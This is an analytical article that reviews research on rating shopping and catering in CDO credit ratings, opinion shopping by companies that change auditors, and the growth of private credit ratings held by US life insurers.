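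To measure the effect of these gaps, the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through their own copy of S&P's model. Switching between them changed the AAA share of a deal by an average of 6 percentage points, or $30 million on a $500 million CDO. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of cases.

Two honest agencies could have published the same grade despite this disagreement if the underwriter had shrunk the AAA tranche until the stricter agency accepted it. Neither agency would then have needed to go beyond its own model.

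### The adjustment test

Griffin and colleagues checked this by measuring each agency's adjustment, which is a deal's actual AAA share minus the share the agency's own model supported. Suppose S&P's model allows 70% of a CDO to be AAA and Moody's allows 80%. If the underwriter sells the deal with 78% AAA and both agencies approve, S&P has made an upward adjustment of 8 points and Moody's a downward adjustment of 2.

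An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance. But those reasons should be unrelated to how generous its competitor's model is. Both agencies had published their criteria before they saw a particular deal, so the gap between their models measures competitive pressure that neither had created for that deal. If the agencies kept to their standards, their adjustments should not correlate with that gap.

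The adjustments followed the gap between the two agencies' models. When Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7 points beyond its own model. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's added about 3.5. These estimates use the roughly 480 deals with complete data and control for the CDO's type, year and risk, and for the experience of its manager and underwriter.

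Some results are harder to explain as catering. When S&P's model was more generous than Moody's, S&P's adjustments also moved down, by about 4 points for every 10 points of difference, although S&P had no business reason to be stricter than its own model. Griffin and colleagues suggest that underwriters often sized their deals to fit Moody's model. If that model supported 79% AAA, an underwriter might sell 80%, even on a deal where S&P would have allowed 85%. Actual AAA shares were closer to Moody's model, differing from it by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.4 for S&P's. The researchers accept that S&P may instead have considered facts that its own model left out but Moody's included.

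How the test measures adjustments could also produce part of the result, because both quantities it compares subtract S&P's model output. Suppose bankers always sold CDOs with 78% AAA out of habit, and Moody's model always allowed 75%. If S&P's model supported 68% on one deal and 78% on another, its adjustments would be 10 points on the first and zero on the second, and the gaps between the two agencies' models would be 7 points and minus 3. S&P would appear to be following Moody's even if nobody there knew what Moody's model allowed. The 7-point estimate controls for S&P's own measure of each deal's risk, which removes much of this problem. Even in this example, S&P would have given AAA to 10 points of the first deal that its model didn't support, which shopping among honest ratings can't explain.

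An earlier paper, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), measured S&P's adjustments in 916 CDOs. S&P's model supported a AAA rating for about 63% of the average deal, but the share actually rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points higher. Of the adjustments, 84% were upward. The manager's experience, insurance and backup credit lines didn't explain the adjustments.

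The adjustments were largest where the model was least favorable. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and S&P approved 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest results, S&P made almost no adjustment and the AAA share was 85.3%. So deals of very different quality came to market with fairly similar AAA shares. Griffin and Tang (2012) reported in the published version that the adjustments also grew over time.

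S&P also departed from its standards by giving AAA ratings to tranches that met only its default limit for AA, as more than nine in ten AAA tranches did until April 2007. Griffin and Tang estimated that if S&P had applied its AAA limit and had not made the adjustments, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

### What later downgrades say about motive

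Griffin and colleagues found that deals S&P had adjusted upward later did worse than others. If S&P had made these adjustments because it knew something favorable that its model missed, the deals should have done at least as well as others. In their basic comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 93%. For Moody's, the figure was 32%.

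They also compared the two agencies' later downgrades of the same CDOs. If S&P had originally judged the assets riskier than Moody's had, it tended to cut its rating further than Moody's did. Most versions of the analysis supported this result, though it was weaker in one. Each agency seems to have returned to its earlier opinion once the securities were sold and a low rating could no longer cost it the fee.

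The losses don't prove a bad motive, because an analyst who sincerely but wrongly overrode the model would have caused the same losses, and might well have gone back to the model when they appeared. Sincere mistakes that followed the competitor's model are harder to explain. The case for catering therefore depends on both the adjustment test and the later downgrades, since either result alone has a plausible innocent explanation.

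In another test, Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compared the assumptions that two groups at one agency used in the same model. The ratings group dealt with the bankers, while the surveillance group had less to gain from pleasing them. The comparison covered 355 CDOs on which the surveillance group had reported within 180 days of the rating.

The surveillance group was stricter. It estimated correlations about 15% higher on average and rated the assets a third of a notch lower. Its asset ratings were at least one notch lower in 37% of cases and at least one notch higher in only 10%. The larger the increase in its correlation estimate, the more severely the AAA tranches were later downgraded.

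Griffin and Tang found the difference even when they looked only at deals whose pools were nearly full, which suggests it didn't arise only because the surveillance group often saw more complete pools and so might have had better information. The difference also appeared before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. On the surveillance group's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer passed the agency's test for that grade, yet the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the first surveillance report. This is more revealing, because an agency that had only made an honest mistake in the original rating would have had reason to correct it then.

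### Whether investors priced the risk

Buyers could have protected themselves by demanding higher yields on doubtful AAA securities, but Griffin and colleagues found no sign that they did so in response to the adjustments or the agencies' private disagreements. Most buyers probably couldn't see either.

He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compared mortgage-backed securities from large and small issuers during the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Buyers could see who the issuer was, and they demanded higher yields from large issuers than from small ones on similar securities, including those rated AAA. The large issuers' securities later lost more of their value. According to Griffin and colleagues, related work by the same researchers found that large issuers had also received more favorable ratings.

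This is consistent with agencies catering to important clients, and some buyers seem to have suspected that they did. But an agency could also have overlooked weaknesses in large issuers' loans without meaning to help them. The higher yields show only that buyers didn't treat every AAA rating as equal, not that they priced the risk correctly.

### Models that underestimated how mortgages fail together

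The main innocent explanation is that the agencies' models were wrong. Benmelech and Dlugosz argue that the models failed to account for how an economy-wide downturn could cause many mortgages to default at once.

A small change to the earlier ten-loan example shows how much this matters. With independent loans and a 10% risk of default on each, the senior tranche had a 1.3% chance of loss. Suppose instead that the economy has a 20% chance of doing badly, and that each loan's risk of default is 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The average risk is still 10%, so an analyst looking at one loan at a time would see no difference, but the senior tranche's chance of loss rises to 7.1%.

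The error grows when a CDO holds tranches of other securities. Suppose a second CDO buys the middle tranches of ten such deals. Each tranche repays nothing if at least two of the loans in its deal default. The senior half of the new CDO loses money only if at least six of the ten tranches fail. The chance of this is 2.6% if all the loans are independent. If all ten deals depend on the same economy, the chance is about 20%, because nearly all the tranches fail together in a bad year.

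Real CDOs had this weakness because their pools held many different securities that mostly depended on the same housing market. In the sample that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, securities backed by home loans made up about 70% of the average pool. Another 19% was tranches from other CDOs, which were also concentrated in housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006.

Model error can explain why agencies that disagreed about many details could all be badly wrong in the same direction, and why a second rating gave so little protection. But it doesn't explain why S&P's adjustments went beyond the results of its already optimistic model, or why they were larger when Moody's model gave more favorable results.

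It's also unclear whether the flaws in the models were all honest mistakes. The risk specialists Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai had warned in 2003 that the usual models did not account for the connection between economic shocks and defaults. In 2004 Moody's changed its method for CDOs backed by mortgage securities. Arturo Cifuentes, who later testified to the Senate about the agencies, made a rough calculation suggesting that the new assumptions were more relaxed, but he did not consider it conclusive.

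If an agency loosened its model to win business, it would no longer need to adjust individual ratings. The adjustment test would miss this because it uses the agency's own model as the honest benchmark and detects only departures from it.

### Competition in corporate bonds and in later markets

Corporate bonds offer a separate test because an issuer can't redesign a company the way a banker can redesign a CDO. In a 2011 paper, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed as Fitch became a stronger competitor. According to Griffin and colleagues' summary, Becker and Milbourn found that the ratings became more generous and less reliable, but found no support for shopping. This suggests that competition can make agencies lower their standards even for simpler products, though it can't show how much of the CDO failure had the same cause.

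Evidence from the boundary between investment-grade and riskier corporate bonds is less clear. Griffin and colleagues cite *Tiebreaker*, a 2012 paper by Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann, as some evidence of shopping there. But Bongaerts and colleagues give more weight to regulation. Many investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so when Moody's and S&P disagree about whether a bond qualifies, a third rating can decide its classification. An issuer then has a reason to buy a third rating even if it has no bad rating to hide.

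More recent evidence comes from Europe, where issuers of structured securities have needed at least two ratings since 2013. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,469 tranches issued from 1998 to 2018. It treated identical ratings from every agency as a possible sign of catering, and few published ratings as a possible sign of shopping. After the reforms, investors no longer demanded extra yield when all the agencies agreed, but the prices of tranches with fewer ratings still showed signs of shopping.

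These yields reflect what investors feared, which may differ from what the agencies and issuers did. Agencies can also agree because a security is easy to judge. Karimov and colleagues acknowledge that the shock of the crisis may have caused as much of the change as the new rules did. They also found that investors in AAA tranches still relied heavily on the ratings.

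## Testing for shopping when companies change auditors

A company that dismisses its auditor partway through the year never receives that auditor's opinion on the year's accounts. Researchers can read the new auditor's opinion, but they can't tell whether the company gained by switching without knowing what the old auditor would have written. For CDOs, researchers could run a rating agency's own model to see what rating it supported. Audit firms publish no comparable model, so researchers have to estimate the missing opinion from the opinions other companies received.

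### Comparing opinions before and after the change

Early researchers used the old auditor's last opinion as a substitute for the one it would have given if the company had stayed. Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies in a random sample of SEC registrants changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. But those that switched did not seem to get clean opinions more often afterward, and they did not systematically choose audit firms that had issued fewer qualified opinions. Krishnan (1994), in *Auditor Switching and Conservatism*, also found no general improvement. These results suggested that companies either weren't shopping for opinions or weren't succeeding.

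A test for opinion shopping should compare the new auditors' opinions with those the old auditors would have given in the same year. Comparing them with last year's opinions can mislead, because the companies' finances may have changed. Suppose that 100 companies change auditors, and that 40 of them received a going-concern warning from their old auditors last year and 40 receive one from their new auditors this year. If their finances worsened and the old auditors would have warned 55 of them this year, changing auditors led to 15 fewer warnings. If their finances improved and the old auditors would have warned only 30, it led to 10 more.

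Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, tested British companies with a method that allows for this. It also uses data on companies that kept their auditors, which the early researchers had left out. A company that considers leaving might stay because it expects a new auditor to be stricter.

### Estimating the opinion the old auditor would have given

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998. The sample contained 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed it. Lennox excluded cases in which the auditor resigned, because the company didn't choose the change.

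He first estimated how the chance of a modified opinion depended on a company's finances, its size, last year's opinion, and whether the auditor was new. This gave him two figures for every company, whatever it had actually done:

- P0, the chance of a modified opinion if the company keeps its auditor
- P1, the chance of a modified opinion if it hires a new one

He then tested whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when P0 − P1 was larger, after allowing for profitability, debt, growth and other reasons for changing auditors.

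New auditors treated companies differently depending on last year's opinion. Lennox estimates that if a company received a modified opinion last year and has a 50% chance of another from its existing auditor, a new auditor would lower that chance to about 25%. For a company with a clean opinion last year and a 5% chance of a modified one this year, a new auditor would raise the chance to about 7%.

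Companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when they stood to gain by it. On average, 4.3% of companies dismissed their auditors in a given year. A gap of 25 percentage points between P0 and P1 would raise a company's chance of doing so from that average to about 10%.

Lennox counted a dismissal as shopping if P0 was higher than P1, which was true of 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%). He estimated that changing auditors reduced these companies' risk of a modified opinion by an average of 18 percentage points and raised the other 686 companies' risk by 1.7 points. Averaged over all the dismissals, the reduction was less than 2 points, which helps explain why the early researchers didn't find it.

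Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied the same method to a newer kind of opinion. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors also report on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors in its accounts. An auditor who finds a flaw has a lot of room to judge whether it is a "material weakness" or a less serious "significant deficiency". A material weakness leads to an adverse opinion that investors can read, while the auditor reports a significant deficiency only to the managers and the audit committee.

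The sample covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, all for companies that had used one of the Big 4, the four largest audit firms, the year before. Companies appeared to shop for clean opinions on their controls, mainly in cities where audit firms had similar market shares and so competed closely. The evidence was weaker for companies that moved from one Big 4 firm to another.

Newton and colleagues found no shopping to avoid going-concern warnings after Sarbanes-Oxley, although they did find it in earlier years. But Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, found it in American data from after the act. Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024), in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping?*, also found it among distressed companies from 2004 to 2015, and found more of it among those that moved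 to audit firms outside the Big 4. The difference in samples may explain the conflicting results. Fewer than 1% of the companies that Newton and colleagues studied received a going-concern warning, so few had much reason to shop for an auditor who wouldn't issue one.

### How much depends on the estimate

In the example of the 100 companies, a researcher couldn't observe that the old auditors would have warned 55 of them, and would have to estimate the figure from companies that had similar accounts but kept their auditors. If the companies that left had better prospects than their accounts showed, as in Dye's theory, the true figure might be 45, and changing auditors would have spared only 5 companies a warning. If they were hiding problems that the old auditor had begun to uncover, the true figure might be 65, and the change would have spared 25. Adding more financial ratios to the model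 can't fully solve this, because managers know things that the accounts don't show.

Lennox's figure of 17% is also less informative than it looks. In the version of his model that produced the predictions, last year's opinion alone determined whether a new auditor would be more lenient or stricter. The 142 "shopping" dismissals are therefore the dismissals by companies that had received a modified opinion the year before.

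Some of those companies may have dismissed their auditor because managers resented last year's opinion, even if they expected the next auditor to agree with it. Chow and Rice had already found that companies change auditors more often after a bad opinion, but Lennox didn't include last year's opinion as a separate factor when he tested what led to dismissals. Companies that acted out of resentment would therefore look like shoppers. His result barely changed when he left out the 163 companies that gave a reason for the dismissal, most often lower fees. But four-fifths of the companies gave no reason, and a company that was shopping would be unlikely to admit it.

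However, resentment can't explain the estimates of how new auditors behaved. Companies that changed auditors after receiving a modified opinion the year before were much less likely to receive another than similar companies that kept their auditors. Either the new auditors were more lenient, or the companies were in better shape than their accounts indicated.

The method is even less convincing for counting how many companies shop. Choi and three colleagues later studied 11,628 company-years of distressed American companies and classed 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers, according to the American Accounting Association. A company counted as a shopper if it made the choice, to stay or leave, that the model predicted would help it avoid a warning. But most companies stay with their auditors every year without giving it much thought. If staying is the better choice for 55% of companies,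 and 90% stay regardless of whether it helps them, 54% would count as shoppers even if none had shopped.

Later bankruptcies help show whether auditors were right to omit warnings. Among the 142 companies in the study that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the supposed shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. This suggests that shopping suppressed warnings investors needed. But if the model resembles Lennox's, many of the "shoppers" were companies that had received a clean opinion the year before and kept their auditor. Such companies are less likely to receive a warning anyway, so shopping may not explain all of the difference.

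The figures on misstated accounts are harder to dismiss. Shoppers that changed auditors were more likely to have misstatements, while shoppers that kept their auditors were no more likely to have them than companies that hadn't shopped. In their 2014 paper, Choi and colleagues had reasoned that shopping should clearly lead to worse accounts only when a company wants a less independent auditor, not when it wants a different view of its situation. After the auditor changes they classed as shopping, companies restated their accounts more often, made larger adjustments of the kind managers can influence, and paid their new auditors more. Choi and colleagues saw the higher fees as a sign of weakened independence, although an auditor would also charge more for a riskier client.

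### What happened to audit committees that objected

The audit committee is supposed to stop managers from choosing a lenient auditor. In the late 1990s, before Sarbanes-Oxley gave it control over the auditor's appointment, it could object to a dismissal but not prevent it. Lennox examined 684 dismissals by companies with audit committees. Public filings showed that the committees approved 65% of ordinary dismissals but only 38% of those he classed as shopping.

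A missing approval could mean that the committee objected or that it never considered the matter. Lennox used the number of meetings to estimate whether a committee had taken part. Committees generally met more often in a year when the company dismissed its auditor, and they met about as often in cases of suspected shopping as in other dismissals. He concluded that the committees had mostly disapproved of the shopping rather than ignored it.

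About a quarter of committee members left during the year of a dismissal. Independent members were more likely to leave if their committee had probably objected, while members with ties to the managers showed no clear pattern. Lennox couldn't tell whether the independent members resigned in protest or the managers pushed them out, but either way the company lost some of the people best placed to resist the next attempt.

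He also never saw how anyone voted, so he predicted each committee's disapproval from the same gap between P0 and P1. This result therefore depends on the same estimates as the rest of the study. A company's financial health didn't explain the departures, and directors who weren't on the audit committee were no more likely to leave. This makes a dispute over the auditor a more plausible explanation than independent directors leaving troubled companies where they could be sued.

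The study can't show how often committees succeeded. A company that backs down after its committee objects keeps its auditor, and outsiders never learn that it considered a change.

### Changing the partner or office within one audit firm

A company can also look for a more favorable opinion without leaving its audit firm. The engagement partner who leads each audit has considerable influence over the opinion. Carl Bass, a partner in the Arthur Andersen group that settled difficult accounting questions, challenged some of Enron's accounting practices. Enron's managers pressed the firm to take him off the account, and it did.

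Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, looked for similar cases in China, where partners sign the audit report by name. Using Lennox's method on 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012, they found that companies avoided modified opinions by changing audit partners. Companies were more likely to succeed if they brought in a large share of the audit firm's business, and less likely if the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation.

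They also compared the partners' own records, which doesn't require an estimate of the missing opinion. When a company's opinion improved after the change, the incoming partner had given clean opinions more often than the outgoing one. The companies that successfully shopped also had less reliable earnings. If their opinions had improved only because the new partners understood the business better, we would expect the earnings to be at least as reliable. Auditors in China competed intensely for clients and faced little risk of lawsuits, so shopping may have been easier there than in countries with stronger enforcement.

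Switches between offices of the same audit firm seem to have a more innocent explanation. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, used American data from 2000 to 2017 and found that companies avoided going-concern warnings by moving to another office. But the companies that succeeded were more often at low risk of bankruptcy, and they tended to choose offices that seldom warned companies that went on to survive. Their later earnings were also more reliable than those of companies that failed to avoid a warning.

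In Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, Hou describes a financial institution in Alberta that appointed an auditor in Toronto, Canada's financial center. Its financial manager expected a larger office there to know more about the business. An office with little experience of a complicated industry might wrongly warn that a company is in danger. If the company then moves to a better-informed office and gets a clean opinion, investors receive a more accurate report, even though the company chose the office partly for the opinion it expected.

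This is good evidence that the search for a better opinion can improve an audit. It would be stronger if the chosen offices were also good at warning about companies that failed, because an office that never issued a warning would never wrongly warn about a healthy company. The companies' more reliable earnings may also not be due to the new office, since companies with better prospects are more likely to get a clean opinion from any competent auditor.

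The benign result for office changes also can't be assumed to hold for changes of audit firm. A new office can use what the firm already knows about the client, while a new firm has to start again and may be easier to mislead. Hou nevertheless favors more disclosure of office changes, because a company can make them "under the radar" without reporting a new auditor.

### Finding an auditor who accepts higher profits

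Audit opinions change too rarely to reveal most disputes over accounting, since an auditor can accept a higher profit figure without changing its opinion.

Suppose a company buys machines for $10 million and expects them to last five years. It deducts $2 million from profit each year to reflect their wear. If it decides instead the machines will last ten years, it deducts $1 million and reports $1 million more profit, although nothing about the machines has changed. The longer estimate may be right, but an auditor will find it hard to prove or disprove.

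In *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, Mark DeFond, Jieying Zhang and Yuping Zhao examined 1,809 changes of auditor between 2004 and 2015. They read the notes to the accounts to identify profit-raising changes in estimates that managers had chosen to make. Companies reported such changes in estimates in 2% of company-years in the three years before they changed auditors, and the rate was about 2.5 percentage points higher in the three years after.

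Changes that lowered profits, or that followed from an outside event such as a court settlement, did not become more common after a switch. This makes it less likely that new auditors were just revising old estimates, or that upheaval in the business explained both the change of auditor and the new figures. Companies that made favorable changes after switching were more likely to later correct their profits downward. Favorable changes were more frequent when the company switched in the last quarter of its financial year or had reported a disagreement with the old auditor.

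One company in the sample, Swisher Hygiene, added $1.6 million to its 2011 profit by assuming that its equipment would last longer. In 2016 the SEC charged it with fraudulent accounting in six other areas of its 2011 accounts.

Unlike the studies of missing opinions, this one compares figures that companies reported before and after the change. It still doesn't show what the old auditor would have allowed, but the comparison with unfavorable and unavoidable changes rules out several other explanations. DeFond and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new auditors knowingly accepted doubtful estimates or didn't yet know the company well enough to challenge them. Most companies that changed auditors reported no favorable change in estimates, so the practice seems real but limited. The published version, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report Positive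 News?*, adds that managers had less success when the new auditor was of higher quality or the company had strong governance.

Researchers can also avoid estimating a missing opinion by looking at which audit firms gain business. CSU College of Business' *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* reports that Elizabeth Cowle and a coauthor found that audit firms grew less if they issued more adverse opinions on internal controls. Clients may be avoiding strict auditors, but strict firms may also grow more slowly because they turn away risky clients.

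### What a board or an investor can check

The date of the dismissal is the easiest sign to check. Lennox found that companies he classed as shoppers dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. Newton and colleagues compared 85 dismissals in the second half of the year with 237 in the first. Using one measure of the gap between the two predicted opinions, they found signs of shopping in all nine versions of their analysis for the late dismissals and in none for the early ones. Using a second measure, they also found signs of shopping in six of the nine versions for early dismissals, so an early dismissal does not rule out shopping.

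Lennox suggests that a company may change auditors late because it waits until it is fairly sure what opinion its auditor will give, or because it needs time to find one that will give a different opinion. A late change also leaves the new auditor less time to find problems.

A late dismissal alone is weak evidence of shopping. Suppose that 17% of dismissals are shopping, and that half of those happen later than four weeks before the year-end, compared with a quarter of other dismissals. Then 29% of the late dismissals would be shopping. That justifies asking questions, but most companies that change auditors late would still have another reason.

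An investor can look for other signs that point the same way:

- **Last year's opinion.** A warning or qualification gives the company a reason to look for a more lenient auditor.
- **The choice of successor.** Among the companies that Newton and colleagues studied, 54% of those that left late moved to a firm outside the Big 4, compared with 33% of those that left early. Smaller firms are also cheaper, so the move may only reflect a smaller budget.
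- **The successor's other clients.** The American Accounting Association reports that audit firms and offices that often accepted shopping clients also did poorer audits for their other clients.
- **The next set of accounts.** New estimates that raise profits soon after the change deserve a close look, especially if the company had disagreed with its old auditor about them.

A board has access to better evidence than researchers, who have to estimate what opinion the existing auditor would give. Before the board approves a dismissal, its audit committee can ask the auditor, without managers in the room, which questions remain open and what opinion the auditor expects to give. The answer may be provisional, but it will be most useful when the dismissal is proposed late, because the auditor will have finished more of the work.

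## Insurers' private ratings, where the user also wants a high grade

Investors who bought overrated CDOs lost money on them, but a US life insurer that buys an overrated bond may benefit, at least for some years, because regulators let it hold less capital against a better-rated bond. If the bond fails, the loss reduces the money backing annuities and life insurance policies, whose owners had no say in the rating.

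### What a better grade is worth to an insurer

An insurer's capital is what it owns beyond what it owes its customers, and it absorbs losses. State regulators set the minimum with a common formula from their national body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The formula multiplies each bond's value by a percentage that depends on the bond's rating. The NAIC now sorts bonds into 20 classes. Until 2021 it used six, so an AAA bond and an A-minus bond had the same percentage.

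The table shows the charge on a $100 million bond. The current BBB figure comes from The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. The other figures come from *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026).

| Rating | Capital required before the 2021 change | Capital required since |
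|---|---|---|
| AAA | $390,000 | $160,000 |
| A-minus | $390,000 | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB-plus | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB-minus | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Suppose one agency would rate the bond BB-plus and another would rate it BBB, two notches higher. The second rating cuts the insurer's required capital from $3.15 million to about $1.5 million, even though the borrower and the interest are the same. With $10 million of capital, an insurer could hold about $317 million of such bonds at the lower rating and about $667 million at the higher one. These figures use the basic charges, before the formula adjusts for how diversified the insurer is.

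The new schedule made the charges follow risk more closely, but it also gave insurers more reasons to want a generous rating. Under the old schedule, a higher rating saved capital only if it moved the bond into another of the six classes. Raising a bond from A-minus to AAA, which used to save no capital, now saves $860,000.

### Ratings that only a few people see

A private letter rating is a credit rating that the agency discloses only to the issuer or a small group of investors. It counts the same as a public rating in the capital formula. Analysts at the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office don't review most of the bonds that insurers hold. If a recognized agency has rated a bond, the NAIC converts that rating directly into one of its classes.

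Life insurers' holdings of privately rated assets grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Columbia Business School research reported by Institutional Investor. The three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller agencies rose from roughly 2,000 to 7,000. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Callahan, 2025) reports that small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA (formerly Kroll) and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use. In 2025, a US senator asked Egan-Jones about reports that some 20 analysts had rated more than 3,000 private investments.

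Private ratings are common at insurers owned by investment firms and at some other insurers. They cover 24% of the rated credit portfolio at Massachusetts Mutual, which says it has invested successfully in private credit for more than 50 years.

Users of private ratings say they want to keep sensitive information confidential. The 2021 change allowed a test of that explanation, because it raised capital charges much more for some insurers than for others, and both groups should care about confidentiality. Gschossmann and colleagues found that the insurers whose charges rose more moved further into privately rated bonds afterward, especially if they were short of capital. These insurers did not make the same move into privately placed bonds with public ratings, so they seem to have wanted the private rating more than the private placement.

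But the reform explains only a small part of the growth. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that it created $33.3 billion of extra demand for privately placed, privately rated debt by the end of 2024, about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers then held. The rest could reflect the general boom in private lending, or a wish for high ratings that insurers had before the reform.

### The comparison that the regulators withdrew

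In 2024 the NAIC's analysts published a comparison of grades for 109 securities that their office had assessed and that later received private ratings. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reported that nearly all the private ratings were higher, by an average of 2.74 notches. The gap averaged 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. Seventeen securities that the office had graded as high-yield, meaning below BBB-minus, received investment-grade private ratings. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) quoted the analysts' warning that using such ratings unadjusted could lead to "the undercapitalization of insurance companies".

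The NAIC withdrew the study that August. It said it was evaluating how its public information "could be misconstrued", and it has not published a replacement. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* attributes the withdrawal to a backlash from private capital firms and newer rating agencies. When Fitch, a large agency, later used the figures in its own report, KBRA accused Fitch of attacking smaller competitors with withdrawn data and pointed out that the sample was 109 of 8,152 securities.

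Both sides in this dispute sell ratings. The sample's size is a fair objection, but how securities were selected for it is a bigger problem. An insurer that liked its grade from the NAIC's office had little reason to obtain another. Suppose the office and a private agency are equally honest and competent, each with independent errors of about one notch, and insurers switch only when the private rating is higher. The private ratings in such a sample would average 1.1 notches above the office's. This selection would produce a gap of 2.74 notches only if each side's typical error were about 2.4 notches.

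Agencies could honestly disagree that much about unusual loans that hardly anyone trades. Honest disagreement alone would not explain why the gap was wider at the smaller agencies, unless insurers took them the loans that were hardest to judge. The comparison is good evidence that insurers gained by getting a second opinion, but weak evidence about the other 8,000 or so private ratings.

### Columbia's count of losses, and KBRA's reply

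*Rating Without Market Discipline* tracks losses, so it doesn't need to assume that the regulators' grade was right. The paper, by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, appeared online in June 2026 and looks at how often insurers wrote down bonds because they no longer expected to recover the full value. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be written down for this reason as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, though the rates were below 1%. The privately rated bonds were also downgraded less often.

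Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), writing for KBRA, describe how the study estimated the gap in notches. The researchers measured how impairments rise from one grade to the next among publicly rated bonds, and calculated that a public rating would have to be about 2.5 to 3.3 notches lower to match the private bonds' record. They then lowered every private rating by two notches and recalculated the insurers' required capital, which rose by between $4 billion and $4.5 billion.

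KBRA raised several objections in its reply. An impairment is an accounting decision by the insurer, and the study counts all impairments equally, regardless of size. The data don't identify the agency behind each rating, so the study can't distinguish careful agencies from careless ones. The gap was clearest among high-yield bonds, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings, yet the study applied the two-notch cut to all privately rated holdings. Even then, the extra capital comes to about 0.5% of what the industry holds.

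The objection about high-yield bonds weakens the capital estimate most. The accounting objection is weaker, because insurers report impairments on both kinds of bond, and an insurer trying to save capital has a reason to delay them. Comparing the shortfall with the whole industry's capital also hides how unevenly insurers use private ratings. The Financial Times reports that private ratings cover 36% of the portfolio at Everlake, a Blackstone-owned insurer, three times the average.

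KBRA and Morningstar both say they apply the same standards to public and private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues offer some evidence against this for the market as a whole. They compared bonds the same company had outstanding in the same quarter and found that, after adjusting for differences in terms, the privately rated ones carried capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower. Privately rated bonds also yielded almost a percentage point more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating. Buyers may demand a higher yield because they expect more defaults, but also because the bonds will be hard to sell.

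### Separating the risk of default from the difficulty of selling

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tried to measure these two risks separately. They first compared the spreads (yields above that of a Treasury bond of similar maturity) on bonds that life insurers bought from 2020 to 2025. Spreads on privately rated bonds were 1.26 percentage points higher than those on publicly rated bonds with the same rating and similar features. Among publicly rated bonds, that is about the difference between A-minus and BBB-minus, so the private ratings looked three notches too high.

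A rating is meant to predict default, not how easily an investor can sell. Drexler and Polacek followed the bonds bought through 2024 and counted those that insurers later reported in the NAIC's lowest class, which corresponds to CC or worse. They found 64 privately rated bonds and 172 of the much larger number of publicly rated ones. With rating and other features held equal, the privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default. In S&P's historical records, BBB-minus bonds default 0.66 percentage points more often over three years than BBB bonds do, so the hidden default risk amounted to roughly one notch.

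Drexler and Polacek found the excess only in the safer half of the sample, bonds with ratings of about BBB-plus or better. There it was 1.3 points, which they equate to three notches.

To measure liquidity, the study used about 160,000 sales of bonds by insurers. It compared the spread at which an insurer sold a bond with the spread at which it had bought it, adjusting for any rating change or write-down in between, and tested how much further the spread widened as the insurer sold a larger part of the issue. Privately rated bonds sold at spreads 0.11 points higher regardless of the amount sold, although this difference could have been due to chance. Selling everything that life insurers held of an issue added another 0.36 points compared with the same sale of a publicly rated bond, for a total of 0.47 points.

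One notch of default risk, from BBB to BBB-minus, adds about 0.57 points of spread, and liquidity adds 0.47, so together they account for 1.04 of the original 1.26-point gap. This split is rough. The liquidity figure looks high because few insurers sell at anything like that scale, but it could also be too low because those that need cash usually sell their easiest bonds first. Private ratings may also cause some of the illiquidity, since a buyer who can't see or doesn't trust the rating will offer less.

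The default count has a weakness too, because the NAIC class of a privately rated bond normally comes from the private rating itself. If agencies are slow to downgrade these bonds, as the Columbia results suggest, the count would have missed some failing bonds.

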